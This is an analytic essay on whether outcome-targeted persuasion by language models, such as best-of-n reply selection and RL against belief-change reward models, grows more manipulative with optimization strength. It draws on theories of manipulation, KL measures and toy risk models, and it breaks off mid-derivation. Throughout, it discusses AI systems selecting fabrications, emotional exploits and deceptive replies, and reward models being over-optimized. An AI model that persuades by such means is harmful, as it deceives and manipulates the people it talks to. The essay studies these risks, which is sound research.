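# Does the risk of manipulation by persuasive AI grow with how hard it is optimized?

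## What it means to optimize a message harder

AI persuasion usually involves a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) arguing with a person for some belief or action. Its operators can let the model argue as it normally would, or they can pick a target belief or action in advance and send the messages that move listeners furthest toward it. This second approach is called outcome-targeted persuasion, and critics say it is manipulative.

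Suppose a voter tells a chatbot that she opposes some policy. The model writes twelve replies, a separate program predicts how far each would change her mind, and the system sends her the one with the highest prediction. It repeats this process each time she answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran this procedure on British adults, with twelve candidate replies per turn in one experiment and twenty in another.

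No step in the procedure checks whether the winning reply gives the voter a good reason. Klenk (2024) argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that influence aimed at a goal is manipulative when the means are not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the listener. He borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks arguments are the best way to win. Klenk counts her as a manipulator even if her arguments are good, because she cares only whether they work. He applies the same account to software such as YouTube's "watch next" feature, which picks whatever serves its goal, and the voter's chatbot fits that description at least as well. Other accounts define manipulation differently.

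One reply to the critics is that their charge holds only against hard optimization. If a model mostly argues honestly, the most persuasive of twelve replies is probably the clearest one or the one that addresses this voter's particular worry. If the system searches ten million replies, the winner could be something nobody would have written on purpose, such as a false statistic phrased exactly right. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related formal result, that a capable enough agent brings about catastrophe by maximizing a flawed stand-in for what people want, unless the stand-in carries an astronomical amount of information about their wishes. It also proves that some flawed stand-ins help when the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but this is an existence proof and doesn't establish whether the amount a voter changes her mind is one of them.

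### A moral question and an empirical one

The reply conflates two questions that need different kinds of evidence. The moral question is whether choosing a message for its effect wrongs the listener however weak the selection is, even when there are only two messages to choose from. The empirical question is whether exploits make up a growing share of the chosen messages as selection gets stronger. An exploit persuades through falsehood or some weakness of the listener, whereas a reason is relevant to the matter and the listener can inspect and reject it.

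For Klenk, the moral question is mostly settled before any experiment, because picking the better of two replies by predicted effect is already indifferent to reasons. If nearly all the winners turned out to be sound arguments, the practice would be less harmful but no less manipulative. Someone who thinks manipulation lies in the message itself, in a lie or the exploitation of a fear, would need data on the winning replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) further divides the moral question into what counts as manipulation and when manipulation is wrong. It also raises the worry that even purely accurate information might manipulate through the selection of facts. In the voter's case, all twelve replies could be true, and the scoring program would still determine which truths she hears.

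A model may produce exploits with no selection at all, so finding a few among the selected messages doesn't show that stronger selection produces more of them. To test that, researchers need to measure the share of exploits at several selection strengths, starting each time from the same base distribution, which is the spread of messages the model would produce before any selection for effect. Zero on the scale means only that no further selection has been applied, since the base distribution is rarely free of pressure to please or persuade. In the British experiments the unselected model already had instructions to persuade, and commercial chatbots have usually been trained on human approval.

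### Reward models, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Engineers have three common tools for pushing a model toward persuasive messages.

A reward model is a model trained to predict the score a message would get. In the voter's case, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on records of earlier conversations to predict belief change. Its prediction is a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what is really wanted, and it can fall short in two ways. Predicted belief change can differ from actual belief change, so a search for high-scoring messages can find ones that persuade nobody. Actual belief change can also differ from well-founded belief, so the search can find messages that persuade people for bad reasons. Better data reduces the first problem but not the second, so a more accurate reward model can make a persuader more effective without making it more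 honest.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes replies, each reply earns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Each round of adjustment is called a step. After training, nobody has to pick among candidate replies, because the model already favors the kind that score well. The score can come from a reward model or directly from a listener. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a teaching text, describes how scores from a reward model usually keep rising through training while results on separate tests of quality peak and then decline. The trained model typically gives verbose, confident-sounding answers.

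Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a chosen set of example texts. Whether it counts as optimizing for effect depends on who chose the examples and why. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on roughly 9,000 of their most persuasive dialogues, so they were selecting for effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned models on 614 dialogues in which an automatic check had found no deceptive or coercive tactics, so that later RL would start from a model less prone to those tactics.

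### Measures of strength

Optimization strength is how far a selection or training process moves output toward a higher score and away from what the system would otherwise have said. The simplest measure is the number of candidate messages, n. Best-of-n means drawing n messages and sending the one with the highest score, so there is no selection at n = 1. The voter's message was chosen by best-of-12.

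Another measure is the fraction kept, q, where a smaller q means harder optimization. A system can rank the messages in a base distribution by score and pick at random from the top 10%, or the top 1%. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a design of this kind, the quantilizer, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. She proved a limit on how much worse a quantilizer can do than the base distribution.

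In RL, the number of training steps is a convenient measure of optimization. Wei and colleagues trained their models for 100 steps, rewarding each model for how far a simulated juror's belief in a defendant's guilt had moved by the end of a three-round exchange. Step counts are hard to compare across training runs, however, because 100 steps at one learning rate and batch size may change a model much more than 100 steps at another.

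Researchers therefore convert to a common unit where they can. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base distribution produces message y, and π(y) for the probability after optimization:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over messages y drawn from π of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The KL divergence is calculated by taking the messages the optimized system produces, finding how many times more likely each has become, and averaging the logarithms of those factors. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* uses this number as the measure of "how much optimization we have done". If a system picks at random from the top fraction q of messages, each message in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence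 is ln(1/q), which is 2.30 nats for the top 10% and 4.61 for the top 1%.

Best-of-n takes one more step. Give each message a rank u between 0 and 1, from worst score to best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that line. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The base density is 1 everywhere, so KL is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners. That comes to ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u over winners is −1/n. Hence:

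KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates n | KL in nats | Top fraction q with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 12 | 1.57 | 21% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

By this measure, the voter's chatbot was optimizing only lightly. Going from twelve candidates to twenty adds about half a nat. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, the number needed grows exponentially with KL.

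The formula is exact when no two candidates can tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is an upper bound, and that it is nearly exact when the same reply is unlikely to come up twice. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value increases without limit as the number of draws grows. Something similar can happen with long replies. If twelve draws produce twelve wordings of one argument, the formula gives 1.57 nats for the text, but selection has hardly changed the choice of argument.

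An older measure, which Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power*, is based on the result. It takes the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and expresses how small that share is in bits, the base-2 equivalent of nats. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes is two bits, since a quarter of the outcomes are as good or better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the idea with a default distribution, which describes what would have happened without the optimizer and plays nearly the same role as the base distribution here. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes power, which shows in the results, from effort, which depends on how the search works. The distinction matters for persuasion because a skilled copywriter might need only two drafts to match the best of a thousand blind samples.

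### Where KL misleads

KL works well for comparing runs of one method but poorly for comparing different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized language models against reward models by both best-of-n and RL. They found that RL used far more KL to get the same improvement, and more before quality began to fall. Best-of-n searches close to the base distribution, while each RL step starts from where the last one ended. Without a penalty for drifting, KL in the RL runs grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. Some of that drift is unrelated to the score, as when a model picks up a new turn of phrase that raises KL without making its messages more persuasive. OpenAI reports reaching around 10 nats by RL on tasks such as summarization before real quality declined. Best-of-n would need some 60,000 candidates to reach the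 same KL, but that doesn't mean the RL runs searched as hard as choosing the best of 60,000 candidates would. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look much more alike when plotted against the reward model's own score.

A single message can also become far more likely while KL stays small. Suppose the base distribution produces one devastating lie once in a billion replies, and training raises the chance of that lie to one in a hundred, leaving everything else in proportion. The lie is now ten million times likelier, yet KL is only about 0.15 nats, less than for best-of-2. Best-of-n can make a message at most n times as likely as before, because it can only choose among the n candidates the system draws. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a related result for reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with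 its size. With such a reward model, some systems that stay close to the base model in KL earn arbitrarily high scores but are no more useful than the base model. A cap on n or a floor under q limits how many times likelier any exploit can become, which a cap on KL does not.

### What strength is not

Model size is different from how hard a message is optimized, although bigger models are often better persuaders. A huge model that sends its first draft has applied no selection for effect, while a small model can send the highest-scoring of a thousand drafts. Gao and colleagues varied size separately, comparing models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that true quality peaked at almost the same KL in both.

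A large effect on opinion also doesn't prove that a message was optimized hard. One good argument that the voter had never heard might change her opinion a lot without any selection. Selection can also have little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that twelve-way selection raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points for open-source models but made no detectable difference for commercial ones in the same experiment. They suspect that the commercial models' replies were too similar to leave much to choose from.

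A campaign that sends one unselected message to ten million people has wide reach but no optimization, though it may do plenty of harm if the message is false. Reach can, however, make stronger optimization possible later, because every recorded reaction is training data for the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL used or the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Once the number of comparisons is the limit, extra search doesn't increase the true reward and may reduce it. If "true reward" is actual belief change, a persuader with a large recorded audience can benefit from a harder search than one with a small audience.

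Conversation length is the easiest of these to confuse with strength, because the two interact in the voter's case. An unselected model that chats for an hour still has a KL of zero, but if the system picks the best of twelve replies at every turn, the divergences add up. The British conversations lasted seven turns on average, and seven selected replies come to about 11 nats in total, against 1.57 for a single reply. The right figure depends on whether the feared exploit fits in one message or needs several turns to build.

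## What theories of manipulation say about optimization strength

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether any of these numbers matters morally depends on the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a distinction experts often draw between manipulation, which influences someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. This distinction leaves open whether it matters how many drafts the speaker went through.

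One version of the voter's chatbot draws two replies and sends the one with the higher predicted effect on her opinion. Another version draws a million and chooses the same way, which amounts to 12.8 nats of KL divergence, but is otherwise identical. On what can be called the purpose view, choosing a reply by its effect makes it manipulative at any optimization strength, so both chatbots manipulate her. On the content view, only the reply that is sent matters, so someone has to read it to judge whether it is manipulative. On the degree view, manipulation comes in degrees, and the million-draft chatbot may be more manipulative.

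### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, an account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls especially influential. The target isn't consciously aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. The manipulator influences her this way by "targeting and exploiting" weaknesses in how she decides (quoted in Carroll, Chan and colleagues, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, 2023).

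On this view, whether the two chatbots manipulate a voter depends on what has to be hidden from her. If it is the selection, both manipulate her when she doesn't know that they choose among drafts to change her mind, and neither does if she is told. If it is the psychological mechanism inside the message, such as a way of framing a risk that sways her without her noticing, then whether each chatbot manipulates her depends on the message its search found, even if she knows about the drafts.

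Disclosure does become more important as n grows. A voter who learns that she is reading the better of two replies has little reason to treat it differently, but if she learns that it is the best of a million, she should discount how convincing it feels, because a search that large might find a convincing case for the policy whether or not the policy is good. An operator who conceals the larger search therefore withholds information that is more useful to her.

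Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in online targeting, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She had no plans to have children and knows exactly what the advertisers are doing, but she still starts to have doubts. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car buyer happens to see through the salesman's trick, the account implies that the salesman wasn't manipulating him.

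Someone who thinks manipulation must be covert could answer that Zaire knows about the pressure, so if she gives in, she has acted on a bad reason but hasn't been manipulated. But a search scored only on effect rewards an open guilt trip as readily as a concealed framing trick, so a definition that covers only concealed tricks would miss some of the exploits a large search could find. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle course and treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

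### Choosing by effect

According to Klenk, a manipulator doesn't care whether the chosen method of influence reveals reasons. His test is whether the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed them. A chatbot that ranks replies purely by predicted effect would have done so, whether it was choosing among n = 2 replies or n = 1,000,000.

Klenk first called this feature carelessness, but later dropped the word because it suggested laziness, when the typical manipulator is a careful schemer. He now calls it "indifference", which fits the million-draft chatbot better because its operators put great effort into the reply without trying to make sure it gives the voter a reason.

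Klenk's account can also cover manipulation by machines that lack intentions, because it treats a lack of concern for reasons as enough. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people generally think AI systems lack intentions, so a definition built on the intent to trick someone has trouble with manipulation that nobody planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests different content, notifications and page designs and keeps whatever gets more people to vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm could easily end up with influences that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them on purpose.

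Klenk suspects that most AI systems can't aim to reveal reasons, because they don't understand causes, let alone what makes something a reason. If so, even a chatbot that sends its first draft has trouble avoiding manipulation, and optimization strength is irrelevant. He wrote this before language models could compare and grade arguments as they do now. An operator today can have one model check whether another's reply gives sound reasons, and discard the reply if it doesn't.

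The obvious objection to the purpose view is that honest people also choose what to say by its likely effect. Suppose a doctor wants a reluctant patient to take a medicine, so she writes two accurate letters and sends the one she thinks is more likely to convince him. This is best-of-2 selection scored by predicted effect, but few people would call it manipulation.

Klenk's counterfactual separates the doctor from the chatbot. The doctor would have thrown away a draft containing an invented statistic, however well it was likely to work, whereas the chatbot would have sent it. She uses effect to choose among letters that already give the patient reasons, while the chatbot's replies are chosen by score alone. A chatbot that first discarded every unsound reply and then sent the most persuasive of the rest would be much closer to the doctor. It might still count as manipulative on Klenk's account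 if its operators discarded the unsound replies only to avoid lawsuits, because they would still be indifferent to the voter's reasons.

The chatbot has to send the voter one of two replies, and either will have some effect, but that doesn't justify choosing between them with no regard for her reasons. People have defended nudges with the same argument, since a cafeteria manager must put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Jones, who can't help bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car, uses this to bump a rival for the same job out through the closing doors. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train.

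The main drawback of the purpose view is that it covers so much. Klenk concedes that it makes a great many ordinary sales manipulative, along with much of what parents do with young children. He accepts this because he doesn't use "manipulative" to mean "wrong". He says an action either is manipulative or isn't, but its wrongness comes in degrees. Optimization strength could therefore still affect how wrong the manipulation is, so although both chatbots manipulate the voter, the one with a million drafts may wrong her more.

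On Marcia Baron's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do what he wants and to be reckless about how he does it. This offers one way to grade manipulation, because recklessness depends on the size of the risk that someone ignores, whereas indifference to reasons is the same however many drafts are generated. If exploits are more common among drafts selected from larger sets, an operator who sends the best of a million drafts unread is more reckless than one who does the same with the better of two.

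### The message that wins

In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. His 2025 Mistake Account extends this to nagging and emotional blackmail, where the mistake is giving in against one's better judgement. On this account, selecting from more replies need not make the result more manipulative. The best of a million could be a clear and accurate argument, which wouldn't manipulate the voter because she makes no mistake, while the better of two could be a scare story.

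Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the ideals that count are the manipulator's own, so he must be trying to induce a state of mind that he himself regards as faulty. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) therefore classes the definition as influencer-centered. It works badly for automated selection, because nobody reads the million drafts and so nobody regards what the winning draft induces as faulty. An operator could avoid the charge of manipulation by not reading the drafts. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the state of mind is objectively faulty, and a researcher can apply that test even to a reply that no human chose.

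*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines both manipulative and rationally persuasive AI outputs as likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. A manipulative output does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A rationally persuasive output does it by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An evaluator can apply these definitions to the winning reply without knowing how many drafts it was chosen from.

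They separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Sound arguments can have bad results, as when one person persuades another to feed a child a nutritious meal and neither knows the child is allergic to it. Manipulation does some harm in itself, even if the outcome is good. So a researcher can't find the exploits in a set of selected messages by checking whether listeners ended up worse off.

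El-Sayed and colleagues also admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client about his body. A winning reply could well contain several accurate sentences and one that works through guilt. Anyone measuring how the share of exploits changes with n should therefore count each claim and tactic separately, because labelling whole messages as rational or manipulative would hide a gradual change in the mixture.

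Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move a listener's beliefs further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. Under these conditions, she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question and has had enough time to think about it. The definitions don't require the AI system to have intentions, and they don't require anyone else to decide what is true.

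Suppose the voter thinks it 30% likely that the policy would create jobs, and under semi-ideal conditions she would say 60%. A reply that moves her to 50% helps. One that moves her to 80% overshoots, but it isn't deceptive, because she ends up 20 points away instead of 30. A reply that moves her past 90% is deceptive even if every sentence in it is true, because it leaves her further from 60% than she started. A stronger search could therefore go from producing helpful replies to producing deceptive ones just by convincing her too well. If she would say 10% under semi-ideal conditions, any reply that raises her estimate is deceptive, and the two-draft chatbot already picks the more misleading of its two drafts.

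The definition also covers selective truth. In one of Tarsney's examples, a car manufacturer advertises a safety award but omits that a competitor won an award from a more credible organization. A program that checked sentences one at a time would find nothing wrong. But the definition takes a lot of work to apply. Evaluators would have to compare what people believed before talking to the system, what they believed afterward, and what they believed after proper study. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and a system run at two values of n would need two such evaluations.

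A more basic worry is that people may still reason badly under semi-ideal conditions. If the voter would keep a prejudice even after a month of study, an accurate reply that weakens it counts as deceptive. Tarsney prefers this result to letting an AI system steer people toward whatever its developers consider rational. Such a system might, for example, conceal a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

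The three accounts share a weakness, which shows when we ask what the system would have done if the scores had been different. Suppose the voter receives a true and relevant argument that scored 0.71, and the runner-up, at 0.70, cited a study that doesn't exist. If she had phrased her last message slightly differently, she might have received the fabrication. On the content view, nothing is wrong with an accurate reply, but she got it by luck, much as a student might get a fair grade from a corrupt examiner only because nobody offered a bribe. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the manipulator as interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", which can be true even when the reasons are good.

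Someone who holds the content view can reply that the voter has no complaint about this message, because it gives her a good argument and how it was produced doesn't make it worse. She can still complain about the system, because of the risk that it would have sent her something else. That seems right, and the risk depends on n. If 1% of the model's unselected replies contain a fabrication, the chance that at least one of the drafts does is about 2% with two drafts, 11% with twelve, and practically 100% with a thousand. The chatbot would send a high-scoring fabrication at any n, but at n = 2 the drafts rarely include one. How often a fabrication is selected once it is among the drafts depends on how it scores, which is an empirical question.

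### Degrees of manipulation

Some philosophers doubt that there is a line between manipulation and other influence. In a 2025 book summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation. In his view, calling an influence manipulative means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. The comparison is more apt the more the influence exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has effects the person doesn't want, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. Cass Sunstein similarly calls an action manipulative "to the extent that" it does not sufficiently engage the person's capacity for reflection.

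Cohen's list doesn't include the number of drafts, but one feature on it, departure from what people expect, comes close. A voter knows that campaigners rehearse what they say, but she probably doesn't expect a system to write a million replies to her last remark and discard all but one. Apart from that feature, a larger search makes a message more manipulative only if it finds a message with more of the listed features.

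Carroll and colleagues use four concepts to describe manipulation by AI systems: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. These concepts show where n could make a difference. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Both chatbots have the same incentive to change the voter's mind because they use the same score. But a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity. Carroll and colleagues use intent to identify the systems that reliably act on their incentives. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

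Under one formal definition they cite, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. If we treat the scoring program's predictions as the agent's expectations, best-of-2 meets this definition, because there was another draft and it scored no higher. So by this definition, any selection is enough for intent to change the voter's mind. Increasing n further makes the system better at acting on the incentive, to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

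Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It increases with n only if the winning replies are also harder to see through. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and Carroll and colleagues discuss several possible baselines. For a question about optimization strength, the natural baseline is the unselected reply, so the researcher would ask whether the winning reply left the voter worse off than the model's first draft would have. Carroll and colleagues also note that optimizing over a long period gives more opportunity for manipulation. For example, a recommender system might make someone addicted over many steps, though it can't in one.

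The standard objection to the degree view is that no point on the scale marks where persuasion becomes illegitimate. If picking the better of two drafts is fine and picking the best of a million is unacceptable, the change should happen at some number in between. But going from 500 drafts to 501 adds about 0.002 nats of optimization, and nobody could defend allowing one and forbidding the other. This objection isn't fatal, since governments set speed limits even though no single mile per hour makes driving dangerous.

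The speed limit works, though, because speed makes crashes worse on nearly every road. Optimization strength is not so reliably connected to manipulation. If the base model produces only accurate and relevant replies, choosing among a million of them may do no harm. But choosing between only two drafts can be enough to manipulate a voter if one is a forged letter from the voter's doctor. Anyone who wants to cap n has to show what choosing among n drafts produces with that model and that audience.

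Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The 2023 draft of that ban, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, covered subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applied if they materially distorted behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, and if they caused or were likely to cause significant harm. The draft wording set no limit on how hard a system could be optimized.

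### Search effort and the listener's scrutiny

A better candidate for a threshold depends on how the speaker's search compares with the listener's ability to check what she hears. Most of the support for it comes from Tarsney, who observes that people tolerate a good deal of mild deception from each other. Lawyers profess confidence they don't have, and advertisers show their products in the best light. He argues that we can tolerate this partly because we have learned to expect it and partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence and skill with words, which limits how much anyone can achieve by subtle means. It is much easier to cheat someone out of their life savings with outright lies than with carefully selected truths. AI systems may not be similarly limited, so he thinks they should meet stricter standards than people do.

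Tarsney doesn't put this in terms of n, but the extension is straightforward. A listener's scrutiny stops some bad arguments and misses others. A speaker who writes two drafts is unlikely to happen on a bad argument that this particular listener would miss. But a search through a million drafts, scored on whether they convince her, selects for whatever gets past her scrutiny. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which builds on the definitions of El-Sayed and colleagues, holds that in rational persuasion a person is persuaded only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny. When the speaker has searched for messages that pass this test, passing it is much weaker evidence that a message is sound.

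A little arithmetic shows what kind of threshold this gives. Let ε be the share of the model's unselected replies that are exploits, and s the share of those exploits that the listener would catch. The chatbot can send an exploit that she misses only if at least one is among the n drafts, so

chance of sending an exploit she misses ≤ n · ε · (1 − s)

Suppose 1% of unselected replies are exploits and the operator wants to keep the chance that an exploit gets past the voter below 5%. If the voter catches 90% of exploits, the operator can select a reply from up to 50 drafts. The limit is 10 drafts if she is tired and catches half, and 500 if a fact-checking tool lets her catch 99%. These limits are for one reply. Over a conversation with seven selected replies, the chances can add up, so the limit for a voter who catches 90% falls from 50 drafts per reply to seven.

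The threshold therefore depends on the listener and the base model. It guarantees safety only below that point, though above it, good arguments might still beat exploits most of the time. The 5% figure is arbitrary, but people can debate an acceptable risk of being deceived more sensibly than an acceptable number of drafts. The bound holds only for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much likelier an exploit can become, so an operator who trains the model on listeners' reactions would have to measure ε and s again after training.

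If the threshold depends on the listener, vulnerable people need a lower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that less intellectually sophisticated people are especially open to trickery, and that financial, social or emotional desperation leaves people open to pressure. For someone frightened and alone, even two drafts might be too many. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people would have to set the threshold for the most vulnerable users or identify who they are. Information that identifies them would also help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

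Trust lowers the threshold too. Tarsney says he relies on navigation apps so blindly that someone could easily route him past particular billboards or restaurants. He expects people to depend on AI assistants the same way for many more decisions. A user who has stopped checking an assistant's advice catches almost nothing, so by this argument the assistant should hardly select for effect at all.

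Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", AI models that assess other systems' statements and add the context they leave out. A defensive system could search for the best rebuttal as hard as the persuader searched for the argument, which would restore some of the parity between speaker and listener, much as having a lawyer on each side does in a courtroom. But Tarsney also warns that competing persuaders won't necessarily cancel each other out. A political party might gain a significant advantage by getting a new model a few months before its rival.

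One problem with the argument is that unequal effort is usually harmless. A textbook writer may spend years on an explanation that a student reads in an evening and can't independently check, but this isn't manipulation, because the effort went into making the explanation correct and clear. Unequal effort becomes a problem when the search is indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense. The comparison of search with scrutiny is best understood as an addition to his account that helps to say when indifferent selection becomes dangerous.

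A second problem is that people can see through an influence and still give in to it. Zaire understood the baby advertisements perfectly well. In another of Klenk's examples, Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the more radical people she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her emotionally, but she still becomes more resentful of the media and the left. For exploits like these, s has to mean the share that the listener resists, and a fact-checker may not raise s. An operator who set n according to how well people spot false claims would set it too high for messages that work through guilt or anger.

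## Models of what a stronger search for persuasive messages finds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a thought experiment in which a malicious AI designs possible futures for humanity and people choose the one they like best. The AI's constraints force it to follow this procedure honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which futures to show. Armstrong argues that this is enough to do harm, because a whole future is too complicated for anyone to inspect completely. The AI can search for what he calls a siren world, a future that passes every check people think to make but is horrible in every other respect.

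He then argues that people could find a siren world without an AI. It was a possible future before anyone designed it, so people could come across it by searching all possible futures for the one that most impressed them. They could also end up with what he calls a marketing world, which hides no deliberate evil but is better than any other at impressing its inspectors. A truly good future is unlikely to impress them most, because happy people don't constantly display their happiness for possible observers, while a world of puppets could display as much happiness as the inspectors wanted to see.

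The voter's chatbot runs a small version of this search, choosing among replies instead of futures, with the voter as the inspector. The main reason to expect exploits among the highest-scoring replies is that a dishonest reply can contain whatever claims she would find most convincing, while an honest one has to fit the facts. Extra checks help less than one might hope, because if replies have to get past a fact-checking program and then the voter, the search will favor replies that are good at getting past both.

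A wider search improves the best honest option but also makes a trap more likely. Armstrong thinks a thousand random futures would almost certainly include no siren or marketing world, but probably no very good future either. He guesses that finding a very good one would take searching at least a trillion futures. He suggests limiting the search rather than giving it up. People could search only the futures they could reach through a limited set of real decisions, since 25 yes-or-no choices lead to only about 33.6 million futures. They could also pick at random among futures that are good enough, an idea related to the quantilizer.

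A commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that traps make up the same share of a small random sample of futures, on average, as of a large one. Armstrong replied that the share matters less than whether the sample contains a trap at all, because people take only the top-ranked future and a trap will rank first if there is one. Suppose good futures turn up once in 10¹⁰⁰ draws and traps once in 10¹²⁰. A search through 10¹⁰² futures would find about a hundred good ones and almost certainly no traps.

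The commenter found this helpful but pointed out that it still assumes the most impressive future is a bad one. The most impressive future is probably not the best one, but it could still be better than average. If how impressive a future looks were unrelated to how good it is among the acceptable futures, picking the most impressive would on average be no worse than picking at random. Armstrong's conclusion therefore depends on traps looking more impressive than even the most impressive good futures. The puppet example supports this but doesn't prove it.

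### Rare exploits and rarer reasons

It is easier to put numbers on the voter's chatbot. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 is an exploit and that exploits score higher than every honest argument. The chance that a given draft is honest is 0.999, so the chance that all n drafts are honest is 0.999ⁿ. In every other case the system sends an exploit:

chance of sending an exploit = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 1.2% with twelve drafts and reaches 50% at 693 drafts. Defenders of weak optimization have something like this in mind.

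Now suppose that exploits are more common, at one draft in 100, but that one draft in 10,000 contains a decisive honest reason that outscores everything else. For example, it might point out that the clause the voter objects to is no longer in the bill. The system sends an exploit when the drafts include at least one exploit and no decisive reason. The chance of no decisive reason is 0.9999ⁿ, but that includes the cases with no exploit either, which have a chance of 0.9899ⁿ. Subtracting them gives:

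chance of sending an exploit = 0.9999ⁿ − 0.9899ⁿ

| Drafts n | Exploits outscore everything | Decisive reasons outscore exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.005% |

When decisive reasons rank highest, the risk climbs to a peak of about 95% near 460 drafts and then falls. A moderate search is the riskiest because it produces enough drafts to find an exploit but too few to find the decisive reason that would beat it. The operator would need about 46,000 drafts to bring the risk back down to 1%, the level for an unselected reply. Capping n, the number of drafts, could therefore increase the risk if it stopped the search near the peak.

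The same formula describes Armstrong's tension if the labels are swapped. Suppose one draft in 100 is a strong honest reason, and one in 10,000 is an exploit that beats it. The formula then gives the chance that the voter receives the strong reason, which peaks at about 95% near 460 drafts and drops to 37% at 10,000. In this case a moderate search is best. The two cases require opposite policies, but nobody could tell them apart from a few hundred drafts if none of the rare ones were among them.

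### The top of the scores

Whether reasons or exploits dominate the extreme top of the scores decides which way the risk goes. The ranks from the earlier derivation of KL make this exact. Let e(u) be the share of exploits among drafts at rank u, where 1 is the best score. Since the winner of n drafts has rank density n·uⁿ⁻¹,

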